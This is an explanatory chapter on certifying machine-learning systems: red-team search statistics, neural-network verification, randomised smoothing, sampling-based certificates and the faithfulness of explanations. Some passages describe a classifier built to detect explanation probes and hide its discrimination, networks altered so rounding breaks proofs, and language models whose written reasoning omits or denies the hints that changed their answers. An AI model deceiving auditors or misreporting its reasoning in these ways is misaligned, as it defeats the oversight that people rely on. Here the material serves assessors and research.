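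Supporters of certification can fairly reply that a thorough search which finds nothing should still raise confidence. How much depends on how likely the search was to find a serious weakness if one existed. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the classifier has a serious weakness. If the search had an 80% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers that probability to about 17%. If the search had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to about 47%.

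An assessor can estimate that chance by planting weaknesses. For example, an engineer could prepare ten altered versions of the classifier, each with one fault, such as failing on patients with pacemakers, and give them to testers who don't know what the faults are. If the testers find eight of the ten faults, 80% is a reasonable starting estimate, though natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

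Testers should record everything they tried, including the searches that found nothing, and when they planned to stop. Otherwise, a provider could report only the tests its system passed. People outside the development team should do some of the testing, because developers tend to overlook the same things in testing as in design. After a repair, the testers need new cases of the same kind, since the classifier may have learned only the old ones. They must also rerun the other tests, because retraining can damage performance elsewhere.

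With such a record, a 17% chance of an undiscovered weakness might be acceptable in the hospital where a radiologist reads every film within an hour, but it would be far too high in the one that wants to send patients home without a radiologist reading their films.

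## What can be proved about a neural network

A search that finds no weakness makes one less likely but doesn't rule it out. Formal verification can do so by proof, provided that someone can state exactly what the network must never do and for which inputs. A network with two inputs is enough to show how this works.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and computes:

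h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many real networks contain thousands or more of these units. The property to prove is that the output y is never positive.

The quickest method follows the range of each number through the network. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Both x₁ + x₂ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2. So y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1, with the smallest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.

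A better method bounds the ReLU from above with a straight line. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting x₁ − x₂ for z gives y ≤ ½ − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2, so y is at most ½.

Two cases cover every possible input and complete the proof. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which is never positive. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = −(x₁ + x₂), which is also never positive.

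When a property is false, a good verifier returns a counterexample. For instance, the property that y always stays above −1.5 fails at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y = −2.

Only one ReLU needed splitting here, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative. In a larger network, each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical tools therefore calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

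### Collision avoidance, from days to seconds

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing two aircraft and outputs either "no conflict" or a recommended turn.

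Reluplex searches for a counterexample by solving linear equations and inequalities. It lets a unit's output temporarily differ from max(0, z), repairs these violations as it goes, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. In the experiments, it could ignore many of the units.

Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. Each statement covers a whole range of flight conditions. Engineers could write these statements down because the five inputs have physical meanings, so "far away" means a distance above some number. But such rules don't fully define good advice, because a network could satisfy them all and still recommend a left turn where a right turn would be safer.

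Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

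### What the 2026 competition settled

Thirteen tools competed in 2026 on 24 main sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting, as in the small example. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

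The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets. Size is the number of parameters in each network.

| Task | Size | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Rewording does not change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice obeys a safety rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes do not change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
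| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny pixel changes do not change the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the problems concern the small sentence classifiers. The type of network matters as well as its size. The winner settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allowed only a few pixels to change. It failed on 77 of 200 problems for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain several kinds of curved function, which are harder to bound than the ReLU with its single bend.

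Counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs. One problem set in a secondary track used a network with 1.2 million input values, roughly as many as the example X-ray has pixels. The winner settled all six problems in the set by finding a counterexample to each.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, which might be a real advance. But the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the designers of this set had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. An assessor should therefore run a second verifier or ask for a proof that an independent program can check. The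 organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

The competition scores do not show how many ordinary photographs a network handles robustly, because the designers chose the problems partly for their difficulty. Ladner and colleagues report a separate, more informative experiment. It used networks trained to make proofs easier and tested each on 10,000 images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

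| Image collection | Largest change to each colour value | Correct | Correct and proved stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 of 255 levels | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so training for provability reduced accuracy. The maker of the X-ray classifier would face the same tradeoff. A hospital with many patients and few fraudsters would be worse off with a more provable version if it missed more collapsed lungs.

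### When the deployed network is not the one in the proof

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer is 1, but a computer working in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, returns 0 because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The order of additions can also change a result, and some hardware varies the order from one run to the next.

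Rounding can break a proof even for the two-input network. With exact numbers, y is negative whenever x₂ is greater than 0. Now let x₁ be 1 and x₂ be one billionth. In single precision, both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ round to 1, so y is 0. The proof was correct, but the property is false for the program that runs. (The weaker property, that y is never positive, survives because rounding cannot put two numbers in the wrong order.)

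In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much this matters in practice. The certifier compares the winning label's lead with the most the lead could shrink within a given distance of the image. If the lead is 0.6 and could shrink by at most 0.5, the label is safe. The certifier itself used exact arithmetic, and its developers had formally verified it.

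On three ordinary image networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the distances researchers normally use, a search found none for the test images. Murray then altered the networks as an attacker might. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but rounding such large numbers leaves errors big enough to change the answer.

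The altered network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray's search found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. In a similar network for CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

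Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with features of the computer they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding can invalidate many verifiers' proofs even without an attacker. This is less reassuring than Murray's result for ordinary networks, perhaps because Murray's certifier underestimates robustness, which leaves a margin for rounding error. A verifier that locates the exact point at which the label changes has no such margin.

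A developer can fix much of this by adding an allowance for rounding. Murray did so and lost few valid certificates, except on CIFAR-10. An assessor should ask which number format and hardware a proof covers, especially if the provider obtained the network from someone else.

### Checking every point on a grid

For one kind of system, the German Aerospace Center has avoided the problem of multiplying cases by checking every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied two simplified collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, one that recommends turns and one that recommends climbs and descents. Engineers already have tables that give the best advice for each combination of distance, angle, speed and other variables. But the full tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight computer may have 512 MB.

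A neural network can store most of a table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore ran the trained networks on every entry and saved the correct advice for each error in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks this smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The researchers call this combination a Safety Net.

| System | Entries checked | Networks correct | Final size |
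|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice for every entry. This is a full guarantee, because the specification covers every input in the stated domain. Even a poor network would pass, though it would need a larger table of corrections.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points, however. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, on average 9 degrees apart, and rounds the real direction to the nearest one. Christensen and colleagues leave guarantees for the space between the points to future work. An earlier version of the method did prove agreement over continuous regions, but for a coarser and more limited set of situations. The guarantee also assumes that the original table gives good advice. The systems are simplified too. The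 turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and a version covering the full range of conditions would need about 1.2 billion entries for each of its parts.

This method does not work for the X-ray classifier. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible films of a million pixels with 256 grey levels, a number with about 2.4 million digits, and nobody has a table of correct diagnoses for them.

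### Certificates that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing works on networks of almost any size, but its guarantees are probabilistic. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the best-known version in 2019. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each, and returns the label that the network gives most often.

Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a share pA of all possible noisy copies. If pA is more than half, no change to the original image smaller than R can alter the winner, where

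R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. R measures the total change to the image: square the change in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, add the squares, and take the square root.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others. If the image lies a distance R from that boundary, a share Φ(R/σ) of the noisy copies falls on the winning side. Moving the image a distance R straight toward the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for the same share, no other shape of boundary allows a smaller change to overturn the vote.

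The program can't try every possible noisy copy, so it has to estimate pA from a sample, and this limits R. Even if all n copies in the sample get the same label, the highest lower bound it can put on pA with 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). This is the same calculation as for a test with no missed collapsed lungs.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | pA is at least | Largest R for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
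| 299 | 99% | 1.16 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 1.55 |
| 29,956 | 99.99% | 1.86 |
| 1 million | 99.9997% | 2.26 |

Each tenfold increase in computing therefore raises R by less than the one before. Raising σ increases R directly, but it also makes the images harder to read. At σ = 0.5 the noise could easily hide the thin rim of air around a partly collapsed lung.

In 2022, a smoothed classifier from Carlini and colleagues was correct and certified for R = 0.5 on 71% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet photograph, an R of 0.5 allows each colour value to change by only about a third of one grey level. An attacker who changed each of a million pixels in the X-ray by one grey level would make a total change of 3.9, which is larger than every R in the table. Certifying against that attack with σ = 0.5 would take more than a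 quadrillion noisy copies of each X-ray.

### An authority's limit and a sampling test

Smoothing certifies one image at a time, but a regulator needs a claim about the whole system. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for producing one. First, a public authority sets the highest failure probability it will tolerate and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. Then the developer uses sampling to estimate whether the system stays within that limit, without having to disclose the network's weights.

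The first stage addresses a gap in the AI Act, which lets the maker of the X-ray classifier choose its own pass mark. Levy and Perl argue that choosing a tolerable failure rate is a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, and that an authority should make it publicly before anyone tests the system. This argument doesn't depend on how the developer carries out the second stage.

RoMA, a method proposed for that stage, makes many randomly disturbed copies of an input and records, for each copy, the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong label. A companion method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one kind, such as images of pedestrians.

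When failures are rare, the estimate of their probability depends mostly on the assumption of a normal distribution. Suppose the wrong label's score averages 0.20 over 1,000 disturbed copies of an X-ray, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the wrong label wins above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal distribution gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. Counting alone could show only that the probability is below about 0.3%, since none of the 1,000 copies failed. The one-in-a-billion estimate assumes that the distribution stays normal in a range where no scores have been observed.

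If the network in fact fails on one copy in 100,000, because a rare pattern of noise confuses it, there is a 99% chance that it fails on none of the 1,000 copies. The scores could pass a test for normality, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

They also cite tests on small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact method can count the failures. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models reading text with typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test, but in one comparison the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points. This accuracy would be enough to check a limit of 5%, but it is little help in checking a limit of one in a billion, because an error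 of one percentage point is ten million times larger than that limit.

Their example, an automatic braking system for cars, nevertheless limits the probability of failure to one in a billion per operating hour. They propose to bound gRoMA's sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that makes no assumption about the distribution of the results. Reducing the margin of error to one in a billion with 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. The example describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

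When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they are, and stating clearly which conditions the certificate leaves out. This is honest, but the certificate then covers only the disturbances the method can handle, which may leave out common ones. For example, a chatbot certificate that excluded typing errors would not be much use, because people make them all the time.

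RoMA also excludes attacks by design. It measures the effect of random disturbances, as aviation does for equipment faults. Deliberately chosen changes can move the X-ray classifier's score far more than random noise of the same size, so the classifier could get an excellent RoMA result and still be easy to fool. That may be acceptable when the concern is scratches on a lens, but Levy and Perl present their certificate as evidence for Article 15, which also covers attacks. A provider would need separate evidence about those.

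A more basic limitation is that gRoMA tests only inputs the system already classifies correctly. The X-ray classifier misses 20 of 200 collapsed lungs, and gRoMA would leave out all 20. If the other 180 were very stable, the certified failure rate could be close to zero even though the product misses one collapsed lung in ten. An authority that likes the first stage could combine it with an ordinary test on representative films, which would count those misses.

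### Two meanings of "certified"

Most proofs about image networks cover small changes to chosen images. They seldom show that the network gives the right answer across its domain of use, because nobody can specify the right answer for every input. The collision-avoidance systems are exceptions, since their few inputs have physical meanings and engineers can write rules or even a complete table of answers. Requiring a proof of correct behaviour before deployment would exclude most systems that interpret images or language.

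"Certified" means something different in robustness research than in regulation. A robustness certificate is a mathematical result showing that a network's label for one input cannot change within a stated distance of that input. A regulator's certificate, by contrast, is a responsible body's statement that a product meets its requirements. A "certified accuracy" of 66% is a research result and does not imply approval by any authority. It means that the network was right, and provably stable within the stated distance, on 66% of the test images.

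A robustness certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. If the classifier misses a collapsed lung, giving the film a score of 0.1, a verifier may still be able to prove that no change of one grey level would raise the score above the threshold.

International standards have started to cover this kind of evidence. After a general overview in Part 1, Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, published in 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It can help an assessor judge whether a provider carried out a proof properly, but the assessor still has to decide whether the property is worth proving.

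A proof can help against a fraudster who doctors X-rays, because it covers every attack within the stated distance. A provider could report the share of test films that are both correctly classified and provably stable, separately for films with and without a collapsed lung. These figures would support the cybersecurity part of the assessment, but the provider would still need a test on representative films to support its claim about missed collapsed lungs.

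## Checking explanations and deciding what they are needed for

An X-ray classifier can be proved stable against small changes to the image and still react to the chest drain instead of the collapsed lung, so the proof does not show what the classifier is responding to. Hamon and colleagues wanted testers to examine explainability as part of the evidence that would be used in place of a guarantee. But most explanations of neural networks come from a separate method that can be wrong about the network, so an assessor has to test the explanations before relying on them.

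### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Suppose a bank uses a learned system to score loan applications. A customer the bank refuses wants to know which of her details counted against her and what would have changed the result, so that she can correct a mistake or contest the decision. The radiologist who uses the X-ray classifier has to decide, in perhaps a minute, whether to believe a particular flag. An assessor cares little about any single film but needs to know whether the classifier relies on something, such as a drain, that many patients elsewhere won't have.

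Technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability relative to an audience, as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The specification has separate clauses on the objectives of users, auditors, regulators and people affected by a system's decisions.

A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft also distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the decision, from a justification, which is information that would be enough to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it. For example, "There is a thin rim of air at the top of the left lung" is a good justification for flagging a film, but if the classifier reacted to the drain, the rationale is the drain. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the output, so a justification can be medically correct and still unfaithful.

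The specification also lists explanation methods and includes guidance on evaluating them. An annex covers their dangers, including over-interpretation, confirmation bias and explanations that are too persuasive. An assessor could use this material to question a provider about its choice of method, but the specification does not set a pass mark.

### How heat maps and Shapley values work

A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. For a model that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is 3 for the first input and −2 for the second, whatever their values. In a neural network the gradient differs from image to image, but a computer can calculate it for a million pixels in one backward pass through the network.

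Raw gradients often look like scattered dots, so researchers have developed variants. Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs by using gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into coarse regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image.

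Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features of the input and the payoff is the classifier's score. Suppose a film shows both a rim of air and a drain, and the classifier scores it 0.80. The score falls to 0.30 if the drain is edited out, to 0.70 if the air is edited out, and to 0.10 if both are. The credit for each feature depends on which one we add first, so the method averages each feature's credit over both orders.

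| Order of adding | Credit to the air | Credit to the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Air, then drain | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Drain, then air | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The two averages add up to 0.70, which is the difference between the film's score and the score with neither feature. An assessor who saw these figures would rightly suspect that the classifier relies on drains.

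However, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the provider compares the film with one that shows a drain but no air. Replacing the film's drain with the baseline's drain changes nothing, so the drain gets a credit of 0 and the air gets 0.10. Both calculations are correct, but the second would hide the problem. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features, because 20 features have more than a million combinations. SHAP, the most widely used tool of this kind, therefore approximates the values.

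### Heat maps that ignore the network

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the new maps with the original ones.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as they should. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its maps for a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values was soon unrelated to the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have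 accepted a map from a partly random network.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has not learned the real connection between images and labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods with an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. On a chest X-ray, an explanation method that behaves like an edge detector would trace the ribs and the edge of the lung, where a radiologist looks for a collapsed lung, so the map would look convincing even if the classifier had random weights.

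*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A failure in the original test may therefore partly reflect the choice of images. Researchers still use the test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model whose maps changed greatly after randomisation, which is the desired result.

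A heat map can pass this test by changing with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing. An assessor could ask for a stricter test based on the two-object experiment. The provider adds a small marker to some films, trains a copy of the classifier to detect only that marker, and checks whether the heat map highlights the marker, which is known to be the right explanation.

### A classifier built to look innocent

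An assessor also has to consider that a provider might cheat, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how. LIME, like SHAP, explains a decision by changing the input many times, observing the outputs and fitting a simple formula to the results. The changed inputs are often unrealistic, because LIME adds random noise to each feature and SHAP mixes values from different records. The researchers found that an ordinary classifier could learn to tell these inputs from real ones.

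They used this to build a system that applies a discriminatory model to inputs that look real and a harmless model to inputs that look like probes from an explanation tool. In the experiments, the discriminatory model used only race for 6,172 defendants in Florida and 1,994 American communities, and only gender for 1,000 loan applicants in Germany. The explanation tools could be made to give innocent explanations for these systems because they were mostly describing the harmless model.

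Researchers have proposed defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). But an assessor could expose a system this crude without any explanation tool. One of the discriminatory models labelled every African American defendant high-risk and no other defendant, so a table of its decisions on real records, broken down by race, would reveal the discrimination. Subtler discrimination is harder to see in such a table, because the groups may also differ in ways that legitimately affect the decision. In that case the assessor would also want the model's code and weights, and should run the model on pairs of real people who differ in little except race.

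### Heat maps against radiologists

On chest X-rays, researchers can compare a heat map with a radiologist's outline of the same finding. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heat map methods on ten findings, including collapsed lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others outlined it independently to show how well people agree. The researchers measured overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate, a more forgiving measure, is how often the most highlighted point falls inside the reference outline.

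Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven. The table compares it with the second group of radiologists.

| Finding | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 27% worse | 29% worse |
| Lung lesion | 76% worse | 66% worse |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 56% better | Not significantly better |

The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. The maps are therefore a poor aid for a radiologist looking for a small collapsed lung, because its thin rim of air is the kind of shape they located poorly. The comparison also favoured the heat maps, because it left out films on which the network had missed the finding. Members of the team told reporters that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*.

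However, a faithful map can score poorly if the fault lies with the network, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the network or the map is responsible. If a classifier detects collapsed lungs by looking for drains, a faithful map would highlight the drain and get a low score for missing the air. A map that always highlighted the edge of the lung would score higher, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on drains.

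Their results for tubes, wires and other devices suggest that assessors should not rely on heat maps to find this fault. The network was excellent at detecting devices, with an area under the curve of 0.969, but the most highlighted point fell on the device only 36% of the time. A map could therefore fail to highlight the drain even when the network had detected it.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

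A Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between one score and the average, so a positive value doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the score, though people often read it that way. Suppose a loan model whose only input is income gives an applicant 0.6 and the average applicant 0.4. The Shapley values have to add up to the difference, so income gets +0.2, whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score or lower it.

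Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any method with two properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score, and if the model is a sum of separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

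The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. One can build such a model by fixing its behaviour near the applicant, then adjusting it elsewhere until the average gives the required attribution. The model only needs to be flexible enough to bend in a few places, as most neural networks are, and the baseline has to include inputs outside the applicant's neighbourhood. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even if one's output rises with income near the applicant and the other's falls.

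No rule for reading the attribution can then reliably separate the two kinds of model. In the worst case, a rule's chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present and its chance of correctly reporting when it is absent add up to at most 100%. Flipping a coin instead gives 50% for each, the same total.

A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tests. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. One study of clinical trials had concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility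 rules had no effect on the survival results, but the theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow.

Correlated features cause another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose every patient with a drain also has a dressing that shows up on the film. A classifier could be equally accurate using either cue, and retraining might switch it from one to the other. A faithful ranking would put the drain first for one version and the dressing first for the next, so it would not be stable. A ranking averaged over several versions would be more stable but might not describe the version the hospital uses. An assessor would do better to treat the drain and the dressing as one feature.

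Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead running the model many times and observing what it does. To find out whether the classifier depends on drains, a specialist edits the drain out of 200 films and the assessor compares the scores. If the score for the film in the earlier example drops from 0.80 to 0.30, the drain mattered, and the assessor can tell this without interpreting an attribution. This method takes more work, and the assessor must first think of drains as a possible factor. Editing can also make films look unnatural, which may affect the network's scores, so the assessor should check the result against real films of untreated patients. Heat maps and Shapley values can still help the assessor choose which features to test.

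### What a language model writes about its reasons

Large language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A model that learned from human writing can produce a good justification without reporting what changed its answer, so the written reasoning may not explain the answer, even though anyone can read it and the model itself produced it.

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), citing an experiment from 2025, reports that models trained to reason step by step mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where it changed their answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some models used the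 hint while writing that they saw none in the question.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four of them. A researcher can ask for the answer before the model has reasoned, insert a mistake into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer with filler as with its full reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

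*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A long calculation may be impossible without intermediate steps, but a model that can pick answer B without any working doesn't need to write them. The same review also cites research showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but also work showing that a model's reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors.

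For an assessor, the mention of a factor in a model's written reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants. If the reasoning describes a candidate as too old, the assessor has found a serious problem, but the model may be using age even if the reasoning never mentions it. Reading 20 answers would almost certainly reveal a factor that the model mentioned in one answer out of five, but a one-in-five average across factors could include some that the model almost never mentions. Testing the model directly is more reliable. The assessor changes the applicant's age, leaves the rest of the application alone, and compares the rankings over many runs, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

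### Should approval depend on explanations?

One response to unreliable explanations of complex models is to stop using such models where mistakes could do serious harm. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models instead, and that explaining unreadable ones perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. A readable model could be a scorecard that adds two points for a missed payment and subtracts one for each year in a job. Anyone can check how it reached a score because those rules are the whole model. A separate explanation has to be simpler than the model to be useful, so it may leave out something that mattered in a particular case.

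The argument is strong for loan scoring and similar uses, where the inputs are a few meaningful numbers and a scorecard may be just as accurate. If it is, the bank gains only secrecy from an unreadable model. Readable models are harder to build for images, where the inputs are pixels, although Rudin gives computer vision as one area where they could replace unreadable ones.

The choice is harder when the readable model scores worse. The X-ray classifier flags 155 of 160 patients with a drain and 25 of 40 without one, a total of 180. Suppose a readable model that ignores drains flags 140 and 34, a total of 174. The unreadable model scores better overall, but the readable one finds nine more of the patients whom nobody has treated yet. This supports Rudin's position, though finding the difference requires testing the two groups separately. A readable model also needs testing, because a rule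 can be easy to understand and still be wrong.

London (2019), a philosopher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors have never had to know how a treatment works before using it, as long as tests show that it does. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. On this view, refusing to use an accurate classifier because nobody can explain it would harm patients by applying a standard that drugs don't have to meet.

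The comparison with drugs also calls for demanding tests. A drug trial assigns patients at random and measures whether they get better, whereas most tests of X-ray classifiers measure agreement with radiologists on stored X-rays. Aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a classifier can fail when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Knowing how the classifier works would help to predict such failures. Without that knowledge, the provider has to test the classifier under each important condition.

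Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanation methods cannot reliably reassure a doctor about a single patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Oakden-Rayner's work supports this, since reviewing errors and scoring each group separately exposed the problem with chest drains.

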